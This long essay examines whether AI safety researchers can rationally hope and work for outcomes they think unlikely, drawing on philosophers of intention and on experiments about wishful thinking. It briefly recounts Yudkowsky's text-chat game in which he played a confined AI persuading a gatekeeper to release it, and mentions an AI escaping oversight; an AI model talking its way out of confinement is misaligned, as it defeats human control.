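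This is the most serious challenge to the redundancy argument, because on this view values and probabilities alone don't determine the rational choice. It succeeds only if Buchak is right that several weightings are rational, which defenders of expected value reject. Even if she is right, someone could adopt the bold weighting as a policy, without any particular hope. The two cases also differ, because Gabriel is gambling with his own time, whereas the researcher might be spending money that could have gone to the hospitals. It isn't obvious that her temperament should determine how much risk the hospitals' patients bear.

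### Calhoun's felt future

Calhoun makes a more modest claim. As Rioux explains it, hope helps a person pursue something she has already decided is worth pursuing. Calhoun thinks people act partly on a felt sense of the future, which is different from their beliefs about it. When success is unlikely, they tend to feel that they are heading for failure, and today's work seems wasted. But a hopeful person's felt sense of the future includes success.

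Suppose the researcher is writing a manual for her deception test, which other engineers will need if the test is still in use in ten years. She has checked the numbers and is sure the manual is worth an afternoon. But whenever she thinks of its readers, she pictures an empty building, and by five o'clock she has written two sentences. Checking the numbers again won't help, because she never doubted them. Picturing a particular engineer opening the manual and finding the page she needs might help.

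Rioux suspects that Calhoun, like other philosophers who appeal to imagination, is only describing desire. She also asks how a background sense of the future can include success without being a belief. If it is a belief, it would be hard to hold for someone who thinks success has a 5% chance. But feelings often depend more on what we imagine than on what we believe. Someone rereading a novel can dread what will happen to a character she knows survives.

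Rioux's main complaint is that Calhoun gives hope no influence on the decision itself. A defender of redundancy will welcome this, because it means Calhoun agrees that hope supplies no extra reason. She denies only that people with sufficient reason to write the manual will always write it. This seems right about many people, including the despairing colleague, who may accept every step of the redundancy argument and still not start writing.

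He could picture a smaller success than humanity's survival, such as his own team using the manual next spring, which is quite likely. Yudkowsky's readers can similarly aim for dignity when they don't expect to live. The danger is that he will start to choose tasks because he can easily picture them finished. He can imagine someone opening a manual much more easily than a treaty clause preventing an accident.

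## Whether striving for an outcome requires believing it achievable

The despairing colleague thinks his team will probably use the manual next spring, but he doesn't think humanity will survive. If people can work only toward goals they believe they can reach, then he can work toward the first outcome but not the second. The researcher, who gives a good AI outcome a 5% chance, couldn't work toward that outcome either, and she would be fooling herself about what her work is for.

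"Believe they can reach" could mean any of four things:

- Success is possible.
- Success is likely.
- Her own work could make a difference to whether it happens.
- She will succeed.

The researcher thinks a good AI outcome is possible and that her project could matter, since it might raise the chance from 5% to 5.1%. She doesn't think the outcome is likely or that she will bring it about. Other people combine these beliefs differently. A man who puts humanity's chance at 99% may think nothing he does could affect it. A prisoner digging a tunnel alone may think his escape depends entirely on him and that he will probably fail.

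### Ten carbon copies

Philosophers have mostly argued about whether a person who intends to do something must believe she will do it. "I intend to go to the concert, but I may not go" sounds odd, and H. P. Grice took remarks like this as evidence that she must. Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Intending is Believing*, go further and say that intending to do something is just believing that you will do it, on the basis of your reasoning about what to do. If they are right, the researcher can intend to run her experiments next week, but she can't intend to make AI safe if she doesn't believe she will.

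Donald Davidson argued that people can intend to do what they don't believe they will do. In his counterexample, a man trying to make ten carbon copies at once has to press hard enough to mark every sheet. He doubts that he can, but if all ten copies come out in the way he was trying for and because of his skill, he has made them intentionally.

Someone who agrees with Marušić and Schwenkler could reply that the typist intends only to hit the keys hard. Even so, the example shows that a person can achieve something on purpose while doubting that she will. If the researcher's test one day helps prevent a catastrophe in the way she planned, that won't be an accident, even if she thought it unlikely.

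Bratman (1984) gives a more ordinary case in *Two Faces of Intention*. He plans to stop at a bookstore on his way home, but he knows that once he is on his bike he tends to go into "automatic pilot" and forget. He still plans to stop, even though, if he thought about it, he wouldn't believe that he will.

Perhaps a person has to believe only that she is more likely than not to succeed. Bratman objects that people need to be able to combine their intentions into larger plans. Suppose the researcher has a 70% chance of finishing her test by June and an independent 70% chance of finishing a paper by July. On this view, she could intend to do each but not both, because the chance of doing both is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. It would be strange if two reasonable intentions became unreasonable when she combined them into one plan.

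Bratman's own, weaker requirement is that a person's intentions be consistent with one another and with her beliefs, so she shouldn't normally intend to do something she believes she won't do. It therefore matters whether the researcher, who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 95%, believes it will happen or only thinks it very probable.

According to Archer, in *Do We Need Partial Intentions?*, the philosopher Richard Holton thinks a person fully believes something when she treats it as a live possibility and doesn't treat its opposite as one. If she treats both as live, she believes it only partially. The researcher plans for catastrophe but also keeps a small pension, so she treats both outcomes as live. Her belief in catastrophe is therefore partial even at 95%, and she can intend to help prevent it without contradicting herself. Her despairing colleague gives the same probability, but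 he may no longer treat survival as a live possibility when he decides how to spend his day.

Holton (2009) points out a drawback of Bratman's view in *Velleman on Intention*. People use intentions to coordinate, and it isn't obvious how they could if they didn't generally believe they would carry them out. A colleague who hears that the researcher intends to finish her test by June will arrange his work around it. If she thinks she has a 5% chance of finishing by then, she has misled him.

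Holton, summarizing his 2008 paper in *Bibliography*, concludes that the main connections between intention and belief are normative, not essential. That is, a person can have an intention without the usual belief, though they may be open to criticism for it. This fits both cases. The researcher can be criticized if she lets a colleague rely on a deadline she expects to miss. She can't be criticized in this way for intending to help make AI safe, provided she tells everyone that she expects to fail.

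### Two targets and one winner

Bratman's best-known example separates trying from intending. A skilled player guides a missile toward a target in a difficult video game. He doubts he will hit it, but if he does, he hits it intentionally, and Bratman sees nothing wrong with saying that he intended to. Next, the player plays two such games at once, one with each hand. In the final version, the games are linked so that hitting either target earns a reward, but both games shut down if he is about to hit both targets at once. He knows he can't hit both, but he still tries to hit each one.

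Suppose he hits the first target through skill. He has hit it intentionally, but Bratman thinks he can't have intended to hit it, at least if he is rational. He was trying just as hard for the second target, so if he intended to hit one, he intended to hit the other too. It would be irrational to intend to hit both when he knows he can't. He therefore intended something less, such as to try for each.

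The long odds aren't what rules out the intention, since the player was equally doubtful in the single game. They are actually his reason for trying both. To simplify, suppose that each attempt has an independent chance p of succeeding, and that he gets nothing if both would have succeeded. His chance of a reward is p if he plays one game and 2p(1 − p) if he plays both. Playing both is better whenever p is below one half:

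| Chance of hitting each target | Chance of a reward from one game | Chance of a reward from both games |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 80% | 32% |

People who want humanity to survive AI can be in a similar position. Two of the survival stories, a ban and alignment, can't both come true, because under a lasting ban there would be no extremely powerful system to align. A researcher might still work on alignment and campaign for a ban. If a colleague calls this inconsistent, she can answer that she is trying for each without intending to achieve both. She is also better off than the player, since she loses only some effort if both go well.

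Holton would say that she partially intends each. Ginet quotes his definition in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, a review of Holton's book of the same name. An intention is partial if the person has at least one alternative intention meant to achieve the same end. In one of Holton's cases, a man has to return overdue library books or renew them online by the end of the day. He knows he may cycle straight past the library, so he packs the books and his laptop. He partially intends to return the books and partially intends to renew them.

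By Holton's definition, then, whether an intention is partial depends on whether the person has another plan for the same end, not on how confident she is. If the researcher worked only on alignment, her intention wouldn't be partial, however low the odds. It would become partial when she also began pursuing the ban.

Ginet doubts that anyone needs this idea. When a tree falls across a driveway, its owner may plan to lever it away with a crowbar, then try cutting it up, then dragging it with his car, and call an expensive removal service only if all of these fail. Ginet describes this as one ordinary intention with conditional steps. He gives a different account of simultaneous attempts. Someone who doesn't know whether a set of double doors opens inward or outward can push one door and pull the other. He fully intends to push and pull, and to open the doors by one of these actions. The researcher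 can similarly intend to do both kinds of work and to help humanity survive through one of them.

Archer also thinks ordinary intentions are enough, and suggests that the man with the library books intends to try each plan. But Archer insists that any account must explain why it would be a mistake for the man to keep both plans but leave the laptop at work. An intention to "return or renew" the books doesn't explain this, because he could fulfil it without the laptop. Similarly, if the researcher says she is working for alignment or a ban, whichever comes first, she could neglect each because the other might succeed. If she is trying for each, she has to do what each requires.

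*A Preface Paradox for Intention* proposes that intentions come in degrees that obey the rules of probability. The degree depends on how far a person has the dispositions that go with a full intention. The researcher might then intend alignment to degree 0.6 and a ban to degree 0.4, and because the two plans exclude each other, these degrees shouldn't add up to more than 1. They would describe her commitment to each plan and wouldn't have to match her 5% credence in success.

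None of these accounts requires her to think success is likely in order to try for it. Even Marušić and Schwenkler's theory, the strictest of them, can allow her to intend to do the work.

### Staying committed when the evidence is bad

Making AI safe may take twenty years. Morton and Paul (2019), in *Grit*, argue that over such periods people often quit because they lose confidence, not because they give in to temptation. A graduate student may cope quite well with repeated journal rejections and still leave because she takes them as evidence that she will never succeed. They also cite a study by Zachary Estes and Sydney Felker of spatial reasoning tests, on which men usually do better than women. The difference effectively disappeared when everyone had to answer every question and so couldn't give up on the harder ones.

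These people may be reasoning well. If another career now has a higher expected value, someone who follows expected value should switch. But Morton and Paul point out that a person who always switched in such cases would rarely finish anything difficult without a lot of luck, since most long projects go through periods when they look likely to fail. Morton and Paul look for a kind of commitment that lets people get through these periods without ignoring the evidence.

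Refusing to reconsider is a poor way to persevere, because quitting is sometimes right, and a novelist who never asks for criticism can't improve her book. On Lara Buchak's account of faith, a person commits herself to act on a claim without looking for more evidence about it. Buchak thinks this is justified only if the person already has a high credence in the claim, so her account would not justify such a commitment to success by a researcher who puts the chance of it at 5%.

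Marušić, in a 2015 book that Morton and Paul discuss, thinks a person who sincerely resolves to do something that is up to him ought to believe he will do it, even if he is statistically unlikely to. Many people who resolve to run a marathon never finish one. A man considering it can use this fact to decide whether to resolve to run and how to train. Once he has resolved to run, though, he shouldn't use it to predict whether he will. If he says "I'm going to run it, but I probably won't," Marušić thinks he hasn't really made up his mind.

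A lot depends on what is up to the person striving. Marušić defines something as up to us if we won't fail at it as long as we try and keep trying. Morton and Paul object that this excludes nearly everything that takes grit. An aspiring novelist, for example, wants to know whether continued effort will be enough, and that depends partly on publishers and readers.

Human survival is an extreme case of an outcome that one person can't control. The researcher could try for forty years and an AI company on another continent could still build something that kills everyone. But whether she stays in the field is largely up to her. Suppose 70% of the people who enter it leave within five years (an invented figure). On Marušić's view, she can resolve to stay and believe that she will, without treating the 70% as a forecast about herself. Believing this would leave her credence in a good AI outcome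 at 5%.

His view asks more of people with power. Suppose a chief executive says his company will probably keep racing toward very powerful AI, since companies in its position usually do. If stopping is up to him, he should be deciding whether to stop instead of predicting that he won't. He might answer that his board would replace him the next day. That would be a good answer if true, but it is a claim about his board that other people can check.

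Marušić's argument doesn't extend to humanity as a whole, so it doesn't entitle the researcher to believe that "we" will survive. Avoiding the danger is in a sense up to humanity, since nobody would build very powerful AI if all governments and companies refrained and kept refraining. But humanity hasn't resolved to do anything, and the researcher can't make the resolution on its behalf.

Morton and Paul propose that practical considerations can affect how a person reasons about her evidence. According to Rioux, they think people with grit tend to require especially strong evidence before they revise an initially positive view of their chances. But Morton and Paul also say that some people persevere out of delusional optimism and ought to quit, and that people living in poverty or facing severe discrimination may do better if they respond to bad news quickly.

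Suppose the researcher initially thinks her deception test has a 60% chance of working, and the first two versions fail. On Morton and Paul's account, she could reasonably wait for a third result before becoming much more pessimistic, because otherwise she would abandon most hard projects too early. The same reasoning doesn't apply to her 5% estimate of humanity's chance of survival, because she has no initial confidence to protect, and responding more slowly to bad news about governments wouldn't make them more persistent.

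Elizabeth Jackson's account of long-term commitment in "Belief, Faith, and Hope" (2021) is easier to apply to outcomes that depend on other people. She argues that belief, faith and hope can all make it rational to act on a claim, because each combines a view about whether the claim is true with some motivation to act on it. A strong desire can keep the commitment rational when the evidence gets worse, and confidence can do the same when the desire fades for a while.

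When success is unlikely, whether the work is worth doing depends mostly on how much the researcher wants the outcome. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that her project makes the difference between catastrophe and a good outcome. Considered on its own, the work is worth doing if she values that outcome more than a thousand times as much as what she gives up to pursue it. If later evidence halves the chance, the threshold rises to two thousand times. If she cares enough about human survival, the chance can fall a long way before the work stops being worth doing.

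Someone can't pursue an outcome through a project that couldn't affect it, however much she wants that outcome. Jackson's is therefore the most defensible of the accounts of commitment when success depends mostly on others, but only for someone who thinks her own work could affect the outcome.

### Kant on ends people are required to have

Immanuel Kant approached the question from the other direction. He asked what people have to think about a goal if morality requires them to pursue it. His main argument, in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), goes roughly like this:

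1. Morality requires people to promote the highest good, a world in which everyone is virtuous and as happy as they deserve to be.
2. Morality can't require people to pursue an impossible end.
3. So anyone who accepts the requirement has to regard the highest good as possible.
4. It is possible only if God exists and people live on after death, so people are entitled to believe in both.

An AI researcher can use the argument without its last step. If people are morally required to try to prevent human extinction, they have to regard preventing it as possible. The argument doesn't justify thinking that prevention is likely, and someone who gives prevention a 0.1% chance already regards it as possible.

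Someone who is certain that AI will kill everyone can agree that nobody has to do the impossible and conclude that he doesn't have to do anything. Kant's discussion of permanent peace between nations in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) provides a reply. He thinks people have a duty to work toward such peace even if there is no evidence that it is likely, as long as nobody can show that it is impossible. To be excused from acting, the person would therefore have to prove that catastrophe is unavoidable rather than just predict it.

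The second step may be too strong. A doctor can work to reduce infant mortality without believing it could fall to zero, so perhaps people can have a duty to pursue a goal they can't fully achieve, as long as they can make progress toward it. Progress toward human survival would mean making it more likely. A person who accepts this duty has to think that somebody's efforts could do that, but she may still doubt that her own could.

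Chignell, whose theory of hope is based on attention, takes up this doubt in his work on the ethics of food. A shopper might stop buying factory-farmed chicken because he thinks the farms are cruel, while reasonably believing that the industry is too large for his purchases to affect how many birds it raises.

A calculation might encourage a shopper to buy one fewer chicken. Suppose producers raise 20,000 fewer chickens each time shoppers buy 20,000 fewer. Then his choice has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of sparing 20,000 birds, so it spares one on average. He can be nearly certain that his choice will make no difference and still have a good reason to make it. But he may not know how the industry responds to sales, and even if he does, he may find a 1 in 20,000 chance discouraging.

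Chignell adapts Kant's argument to the shopper's case. People who see no chance that their efforts matter tend to become demoralized and then give up on their moral commitments. To keep going, the shopper needs to be able to hope that his choice makes a difference, which he can do even if he thinks it very unlikely. Unlike Marušić's marathon runner, he doesn't need to believe that he will succeed.

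An engineer who was among the last of the 1,324 people counted as signing the "Pacing the Frontier" letter could reason the same way. Adding her name probably changed nothing, but a colleague may have seen it and decided to speak up. She can hope this happened even if she doesn't think it likely.

The argument depends on a psychological claim that may not be true of everyone. Carol, the imaginary safety worker who feels hopeless and works hard anyway, doesn't need the hope that Chignell wants to protect. The argument also assumes that the shopper is right to give up chicken. It can help him keep a good resolution but not work out which resolutions are good, so the engineer would need other reasons to think signing letters is a sensible use of her time.

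### Trying to try

In his 2008 essay "Trying to Try", Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that saying she will try can weaken a researcher's effort, even though it seems modest and honest when she doesn't expect to succeed. If her goal is to try, she can reach it without solving the problem. She thinks of something that would count as a reasonable effort, does it, and feels she has done her part, rather than looking for whatever is most likely to solve the problem.

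In "Shut Up and Do the Impossible!", published the same month, he applies this to problems that seem impossible because nobody can see how to solve them. His example is a game he had played over text chat. He played an AI locked inside a computer, and his opponent, who was sure that no AI could talk its way out, decided whether to release it. He won the first two games. He later played for higher stakes, winning one game and losing two, and then stopped playing.

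Three wins in five is impressive if the task looked impossible, but it is weak evidence for his advice, because he didn't publish the conversations and nobody knows how he would have done if he had only been trying to try. The advice is more persuasive as a description of familiar behavior. A student who has promised his parents that he will try to find a summer job can send two applications on Monday, do nothing more that week, and still say he tried.

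Yudkowsky's warning seems to conflict with Archer's suggestion that people pursuing uncertain plans intend to try. But the player in Bratman's video games watches each target, adjusts his aim by what he sees, and stops because he has hit one. He is trying in a sense that Yudkowsky has no reason to criticize, unlike the student, who stops when he feels that he has made an effort, whether or not anybody has offered him a job.

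The researcher can apply the same test to herself. If her third experiment fails and she asks which change would give the fourth a better chance, she is still aiming at the target. If she instead asks whether three experiments are enough for a respectable paper, she may have started trying to try. She can take Yudkowsky's advice without raising her 5% estimate, because the advice is about what she aims at, not what she predicts.

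The advice also seems to conflict with his later essay on dying with dignity, but he says there that dignity increases only when humanity's odds of survival increase, so people can't earn it just by appearing to work on the problem.

At most, these arguments show that a person can strive for an outcome as long as she isn't certain that it is impossible or that her work can't affect it. She doesn't have to believe that success is likely or that she will succeed. But she usually needs to believe that she will do the smaller things that are up to her, such as finishing the experiment she has promised a colleague, because otherwise she can't plan and nobody can rely on her.

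The researcher easily meets this condition at 5%, and she would still meet it at 0.1%. Someone who is certain of doom doesn't meet it. He can keep coming to work out of loyalty to his team or because he enjoys the research, but he is no longer working to save humanity. Similarly, a man who is sure his late wife's rose bush is dead may keep watering it for her sake, but he isn't trying to keep it alive.

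## Whether hoping distorts probability estimates

The researcher can work toward a good AI outcome while giving it a 5% chance, but she badly wants that outcome, and the wish may have raised her estimate. If the evidence supports less than 3%, she should work on the tool for hospitals and banks instead.

The nineteenth-century philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer, in *Hope/desperation (Schopenhauer)*, calls hope a "folly of the heart" that makes an event seem likely even when the odds are a thousand to one against it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought hope sharpens our perception of some things but can stop us from grasping other important ones. He allowed that it sometimes motivates and supports the intellect.

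Schopenhauer defines hope as the result of confusing the wish that something will happen with the probability that it will. That can't be true of everyone, because a patient who hopes for remission and correctly repeats her doctor's figure of 2% hasn't confused the two. But he could still be right that hoping for something tends to make people think it more likely, and psychologists can test that.

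### One comforting assumption after another

In his essay on dying with dignity, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes how the distortion can grow. He imagines someone with a clever scheme for saving the world, who reasons that she may as well assume it will work, because everyone will die if it doesn't. Then she learns another unpleasant fact and assumes it away for the same reason. Yudkowsky thinks that even if expected value could justify risking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could use the argument only once, and he says that in practice people don't keep track of how many times they have used it.

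Suppose the researcher's plan needs five things to go right. Her training method has to work, her company has to adopt it, rivals have to copy it, governments have to enforce it, and nobody can find a way around it. If each has a 20% chance and they are independent, the chance of all five is

0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about 0.03%.

Someone who considers the steps of a plan one at a time never sees a probability below 20%. She may feel that the plan has a 20% chance of working when the chance that every step succeeds is about 1 in 3,000.

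Real assumptions are rarely independent. For example, companies and governments would be more likely to use the method if it worked brilliantly. If the first of five assumptions has a 20% chance and each later one has a 60% chance once the earlier ones have held, the plan has a 2.6% chance, about 80 times what it would be if all five were independent and had a 20% chance each. The calculation is different for alternatives, where only one has to succeed. If five independent routes each have a 20% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The survival stories are alternatives, though each may depend on a long list of assumptions.

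A person can also talk herself out of worrying by multiplying probabilities. If she divides the path to catastrophe into five steps and gives each an 80% chance, she'll put p(doom) at 33%, and she can lower it further by inventing a sixth step. The multiplication is useful only if she lists the steps that catastrophe requires and estimates how likely each is given the earlier ones.

None of this counts against planning around one unlikely success. A card player who plays as if she'll draw one of her two saving cards makes a single assumption and knows its probability. The researcher chose alignment work because it was worth 100 if alignment proved tractable, which she thought 5% likely. But if the project also needs her company to adopt the method and rivals to copy it, with a 20% chance of each, its chance of success is 0.2% and its expected value falls from 5 to 0.2, below the hospital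 tool's 3. She might have left out those two conditions because of hope, but haste could also explain the omission.

### Wanting, predicting and estimating

People often expect what they want, but that doesn't show that wanting it is the cause. Before the 1932 US presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, and 73% of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. Some of them may have backed the man they already thought would win. To rule this out, an experimenter has to decide which outcome each person will want. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) reviewed experiments that did this with outcomes the participants couldn't control.

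In the earliest of these, from 1951, children drew from packs of cards after learning how many were picture cards. Drawing a picture card won a point with some packs and lost a point with others. When one card in ten was a picture, almost half the children expected to draw one if it would win a point, and none did if it would lose one. That comes close to the folly Schopenhauer described. The effect was smaller among undergraduates. Across all the packs, 61% expected a picture card when it would win a point and 48% when it would lose one.

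Krizan and Windschitl combined the results of the studies that reported enough detail:

| What people judged | How they answered | Samples | People | Average effect of desire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games of chance | Yes-or-no prediction | 12 | 841 | Odds ratio 2.26 |
| Games of chance | Probability or confidence | 9 | 286 | g = 0.01 |
| Contests and other realistic events | Probability | 5 | 409 | g = 0.20 |

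An odds ratio of 2.26 means that if 50% of people predict a card when they don't want it, about 69% predict it when they do want it. The measure g is the difference between two averages, expressed in standard deviations, and psychologists usually call a g of 0.2 small.

Desire had a clear effect on yes-or-no predictions but none, on average, on probability estimates in games of chance. A likely reason is that anyone who knows that half the cards are picture cards can just answer "50%". If she has to say yes or no, those odds favor neither answer, so she may pick the one she hopes is true.

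In *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect*, Bar-Hillel and Budescu (1995) looked hard for evidence that wanting an outcome makes people think it more likely, and mostly failed to find it. In four experiments, people estimated the chance of drawing one of two colors from a grid or a jar of beads. They gave no higher estimates when the color would win them money than when it would lose them money. In two more, people read stories about rivals, such as parents fighting for custody of a child. Making one rival more appealing didn't make people think that rival more likely to win, although promising people a prize if one side won had a slight effect. In the last experiment, some people would win a prize if the Dow Jones moved by more than 20 points in a week, and others would win if it didn't. Both groups thought a large move about equally likely.

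Bar-Hillel and Budescu concluded that desire can affect which evidence comes to mind, but not how people judge the evidence they are given. A 1999 experiment by W. P. Klein, which Krizan and Windschitl describe, partly fits this. People would win $15 if a particular contestant beat an opponent at estimating numbers of dots. The prize raised their estimates of the contestant's chances only if they had first learned that the contestant had won the opening round. They seem to have needed some evidence to interpret hopefully. An AI safety researcher may likewise be more prone to overconfidence after one promising result than with no results at all.

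Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Amar (2008), in *Wishful thinking in predicting world cup results*, looked for wishful thinking again, this time in soccer predictions. People who were promised money if a randomly chosen team won its next game rated that team's chances higher than did people who were promised money if its rival won. A follow-up study made the researchers doubt that wishful thinking caused the difference, and they subtitled their chapter "Still elusive". The promise of money also draws attention to a team, which might be enough to raise an estimate.

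### Football fans who learned and stayed biased

A small prize may not create the kind of desire people have about their health or their children. Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011), in *Hope Over Experience*, therefore studied fans of American professional football, who already cared a great deal. Each week of the 17-week 2008 season, fans predicted the results of upcoming games and could win money for accuracy. The analysis covers the 386 fans who completed at least 14 weekly surveys.

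Fans predicted wins for their favorite teams 69% of the time, but those teams won only half their games. The bias was as strong after four months as after four weeks. Fans were about 19 percentage points more likely to predict a win for a team if it was their favorite, and still about 16 points more likely after Massey and colleagues controlled for the team's quality and how well the fans knew it. Half the fans also rated each week how much they wanted their team to win, and a stronger desire was associated with more optimism.

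Over the season, the fans did get better at telling which games their team was likely to win. Massey and colleagues compare two weather forecasters in a city where the average temperature is 50°F. One predicts 50°F every day, so she is right on average but can't tell a warm day from a cold one. The other can tell them apart, but his predictions average 60°F. The fans became more like the second forecaster. Similarly, a researcher could get better at recognizing which oversight methods are most promising and still overestimate all of them.

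Some fans might have predicted a win out of loyalty without believing it. Simmons and Massey (2012) tested this in *Is Optimism Real?* by offering 770 fans either $5 or $50 for correctly predicting one game. Among those whose favorite team was playing, 81% of fans offered $5 predicted it would win, compared with 76% of those offered $50, a difference that could be due to chance. Bias also remained among the 313 participants who gave every sign of believing their own predictions.

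### Wishful thinking under threat

The researcher fears a terrible outcome as well as wanting a good one. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2022) reports four experiments on how people judge threats, with 1,116 participants. In the first, a striped pattern flashed on a screen for 150 milliseconds, and participants said whether it tilted left or right. One direction meant a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock a few seconds later. Their answers couldn't affect the shock, and they could earn money by being accurate. In the other experiments, the threat was losing money, and the last two also used different visual tasks.

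On average, people identified 78.0% of the safe patterns correctly but only 69.7% of the threatening ones. The gap was about 4 points in the shock experiment and 17 in the first experiment with money. In all four experiments, it was larger when the patterns were harder to tell apart. In the shock experiment, it was about 8 points for the hardest patterns and 2.5 for the others.

Engelmann and colleagues had modeled wishful thinking as a trade-off between comfort and accuracy. If W is the difference between how strongly a person believes the correct answer when it is safe and when it is threatening, their model gives

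W = 2σqZ ÷ (M + 2λ).

Here Z is how bad the shock is, q is the probability of a shock after a threatening pattern, σ is how much the person minds waiting for a possible shock, M is the prize for accuracy, and λ is how hard it is mentally for the person to deceive themselves, which increases as the evidence gets clearer.

The result about hard patterns fits the formula, but two other results don't. Raising the accuracy prize, by a factor of 200 in two of the experiments, didn't reduce the bias overall. Raising the possible loss from 10 pence to £5 made people more anxious but increased the bias by only 2.7 points, which could be chance. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would be about as large a Z as there could be, so if the formula were right about Z, people who feared AI would give absurdly low estimates of the danger. The experiments don't support that, though £5 may be too small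 a loss to tell.

### Whether these experiments are about hope

Massey and colleagues use "hope" in their title, but they measured which teams people liked and how much they wanted those teams to win. The studies with cards, beads and prizes also concern desire, and Engelmann and colleagues studied fear. On the standard account, anyone who wants an outcome and thinks it possible hopes for it, so desire and hope differ little. But Bovens thinks hope also requires mental imagery, and Chignell thinks it requires a focus on the outcome as possible. The experimenters didn't vary imagery or focus.

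The researcher and her despairing colleague want a good AI outcome equally, so if wanting it raises people's estimates, it should raise his as well as hers. The experiments therefore don't show that she would become more accurate by giving up hope, because a bias that comes from desire would remain as long as she wanted humanity to survive.

Hope could still have an effect of its own by directing attention. If the researcher's hope keeps her thinking about how things could go right, she may think of those possibilities first when she makes an estimate. Kant recommended something like this for moral purposes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one scholar describes him as recommending a view of history with a "confirmation bias", in which people look for signs that moral demands are being met. Looking for such signs may help a reformer persevere, but it is a poor way to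 make a forecast. Someone could test the effect of hope by offering two groups the same prize if an outcome occurs, asking only one group to imagine that outcome vividly, and comparing their estimates.

Barnfield and Johns's survey and the study of football supporters by Bury, Wenzel and Woodyatt did measure hope. In both, people could be hopeful without expecting things to go well, which is mildly reassuring, but neither tested whether making a person more hopeful raises her probability estimate.

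### From football to p(doom)

Wishful thinking is likely to persist in AI forecasting because the evidence is ambiguous, the stakes are personal, and feedback is rare. A sports fan learns on Sunday whether his prediction was right. But if humanity is still here in 2040, someone who put p(doom) at 95% can say we were lucky, and if it isn't, no one will be left to check the forecast. Krizan and Windschitl suggest that people's wishes affect their predictions less when they expect events to prove them right or wrong. Yet the fans were still biased, even though they knew their predictions would be tested every week.

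There are also reasons to expect less bias. Engelmann's participants saw most of the patterns only briefly, while the researcher has had years to think and colleagues to argue with. She also states a probability, and in games of chance desire had no average effect on the probabilities people gave. But those players knew the true odds of drawing a card. Since nobody knows the true odds of AI catastrophe, the studies of realistic contests, where desire had a small effect, are a closer comparison.

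Even a moderate bias could change what she ought to do. If her wish had multiplied her odds of a good outcome by 2.26, the figure for yes-or-no predictions about cards, the unbiased estimate would be 2.3% instead of 5%, and she should switch to the hospital tool. (This is only an illustration, because the card studies don't show how far a wish would move an estimate like hers.)

A job might also influence someone's p(doom). An employee of an AI company has reason to want the danger to be small, and a full-time campaigner has some reason to want the warnings to be right. In a 1993 experiment, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave people the role of plaintiff or defendant in the same lawsuit and rewarded them for accurately predicting the judge's award. The plaintiffs predicted significantly higher awards than the defendants did, and the disagreement kept some pairs from settling. These people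 had held their roles only briefly, so a career could have a larger effect.

Public estimates of p(doom) can't show whether hoping distorts them. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone has a good reason not to join an AI company, so staff and outsiders could give very different figures even if working at one never changed anyone's mind. Individual cases don't help much either. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic, and Evan Hubinger, who stayed, reportedly gave similar figures. Asking the same people for their estimates before and after they changed jobs would give better evidence, though a researcher might have moved because she had changed her mind.

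### Errors toward doom

Schopenhauer's charge applies to people who are too optimistic, but people can also be too pessimistic. In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, Ruby writes that expecting doom can make a person depressed, and that depression then seems to make all her predictions gloomier. If so, the researcher's colleague may have started at 8%, become miserable about it, and dropped to 5% without learning anything new.

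Ruby connects his temptation to become certain of doom with ambiguity aversion, which he describes as a preference for something certain and quite bad over something uncertain and less bad. But this is a preference about outcomes, and people who dislike uncertainty won't necessarily come to believe the worst. A patient might hate waiting for a test result so much that he would almost rather have bad news, and still estimate his chances correctly. Ruby's account is honest and plausible, but it comes from one person observing himself.

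Some of the experiments support the idea that people brace for bad news. Engelmann and colleagues found less wishful thinking in people who said they tend to expect the worst to avoid disappointment. A few participants had the opposite bias and recognized the threatening patterns better than the safe ones. These differences were fairly stable for each person, so the average result is a poor guide to whether a particular forecaster is too hopeful or too gloomy.

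Difficulty can also produce pessimism. In another experiment, Krizan and Windschitl asked people to estimate their teammate's chances in a trivia contest against a member of another team, and offered them money if the teammate won. The participants were too optimistic about easy categories, such as fast-food chains, and too pessimistic about hard ones, such as baroque music. The opponent presumably knew no more about baroque music than the teammate did. Someone who thinks about AI safety all day could make a similar mistake, counting every obstacle that safety teams face and forgetting the obstacles facing an AI system that tried to escape.

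Pessimists in the field may also want to seem serious to one another. None of these pressures reliably offsets wishful thinking, and someone who raises her p(doom) by a few percentage points to correct for hope might be adjusting it in the wrong direction.

### Safeguards and how well they work

Paying people to be accurate is the most tested safeguard, and on its own it has mostly failed. It didn't remove the football fans' bias, and overall it didn't reduce the bias in Engelmann's experiments. There was an exception in the fourth experiment, where participants had up to 40 seconds to decide whether most of 100 dots were red or blue. About 38% said they had sometimes counted the dots. With a larger prize, these people took more time, became more accurate and showed less wishful thinking. They had chosen to count, so they may have differed from the others in some other way, but the result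 suggests that effort helps when it makes the evidence clearer. For the researcher, running another experiment is probably better than thinking harder about her 5% estimate.

She could also write down her credence before deciding what to hope for. That is impossible with human survival, which she wanted long before she heard of AI, but it makes more sense with smaller hopes. Before joining a project on a new oversight method, she could record how likely she thinks it is to work, and later ask whether she has learned anything that justifies a higher figure. The football study is a partial test of keeping records. Fans made predictions before each game and could see their running scores on a website, yet their bias persisted. A record would help her notice a bias, but she would still have to correct it.

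Outsiders can help a hopeful person estimate probabilities because they don't share the hope. Simmons and Massey compared fans with people who were neutral about both teams. Fans of the weaker team were much less likely than neutral people to predict that the stronger team would win. But fans of the stronger team correctly favored it more often than neutral people did, so an outsider's forecast isn't always better. The study didn't test whether fans would change their minds after hearing a neutral opinion.

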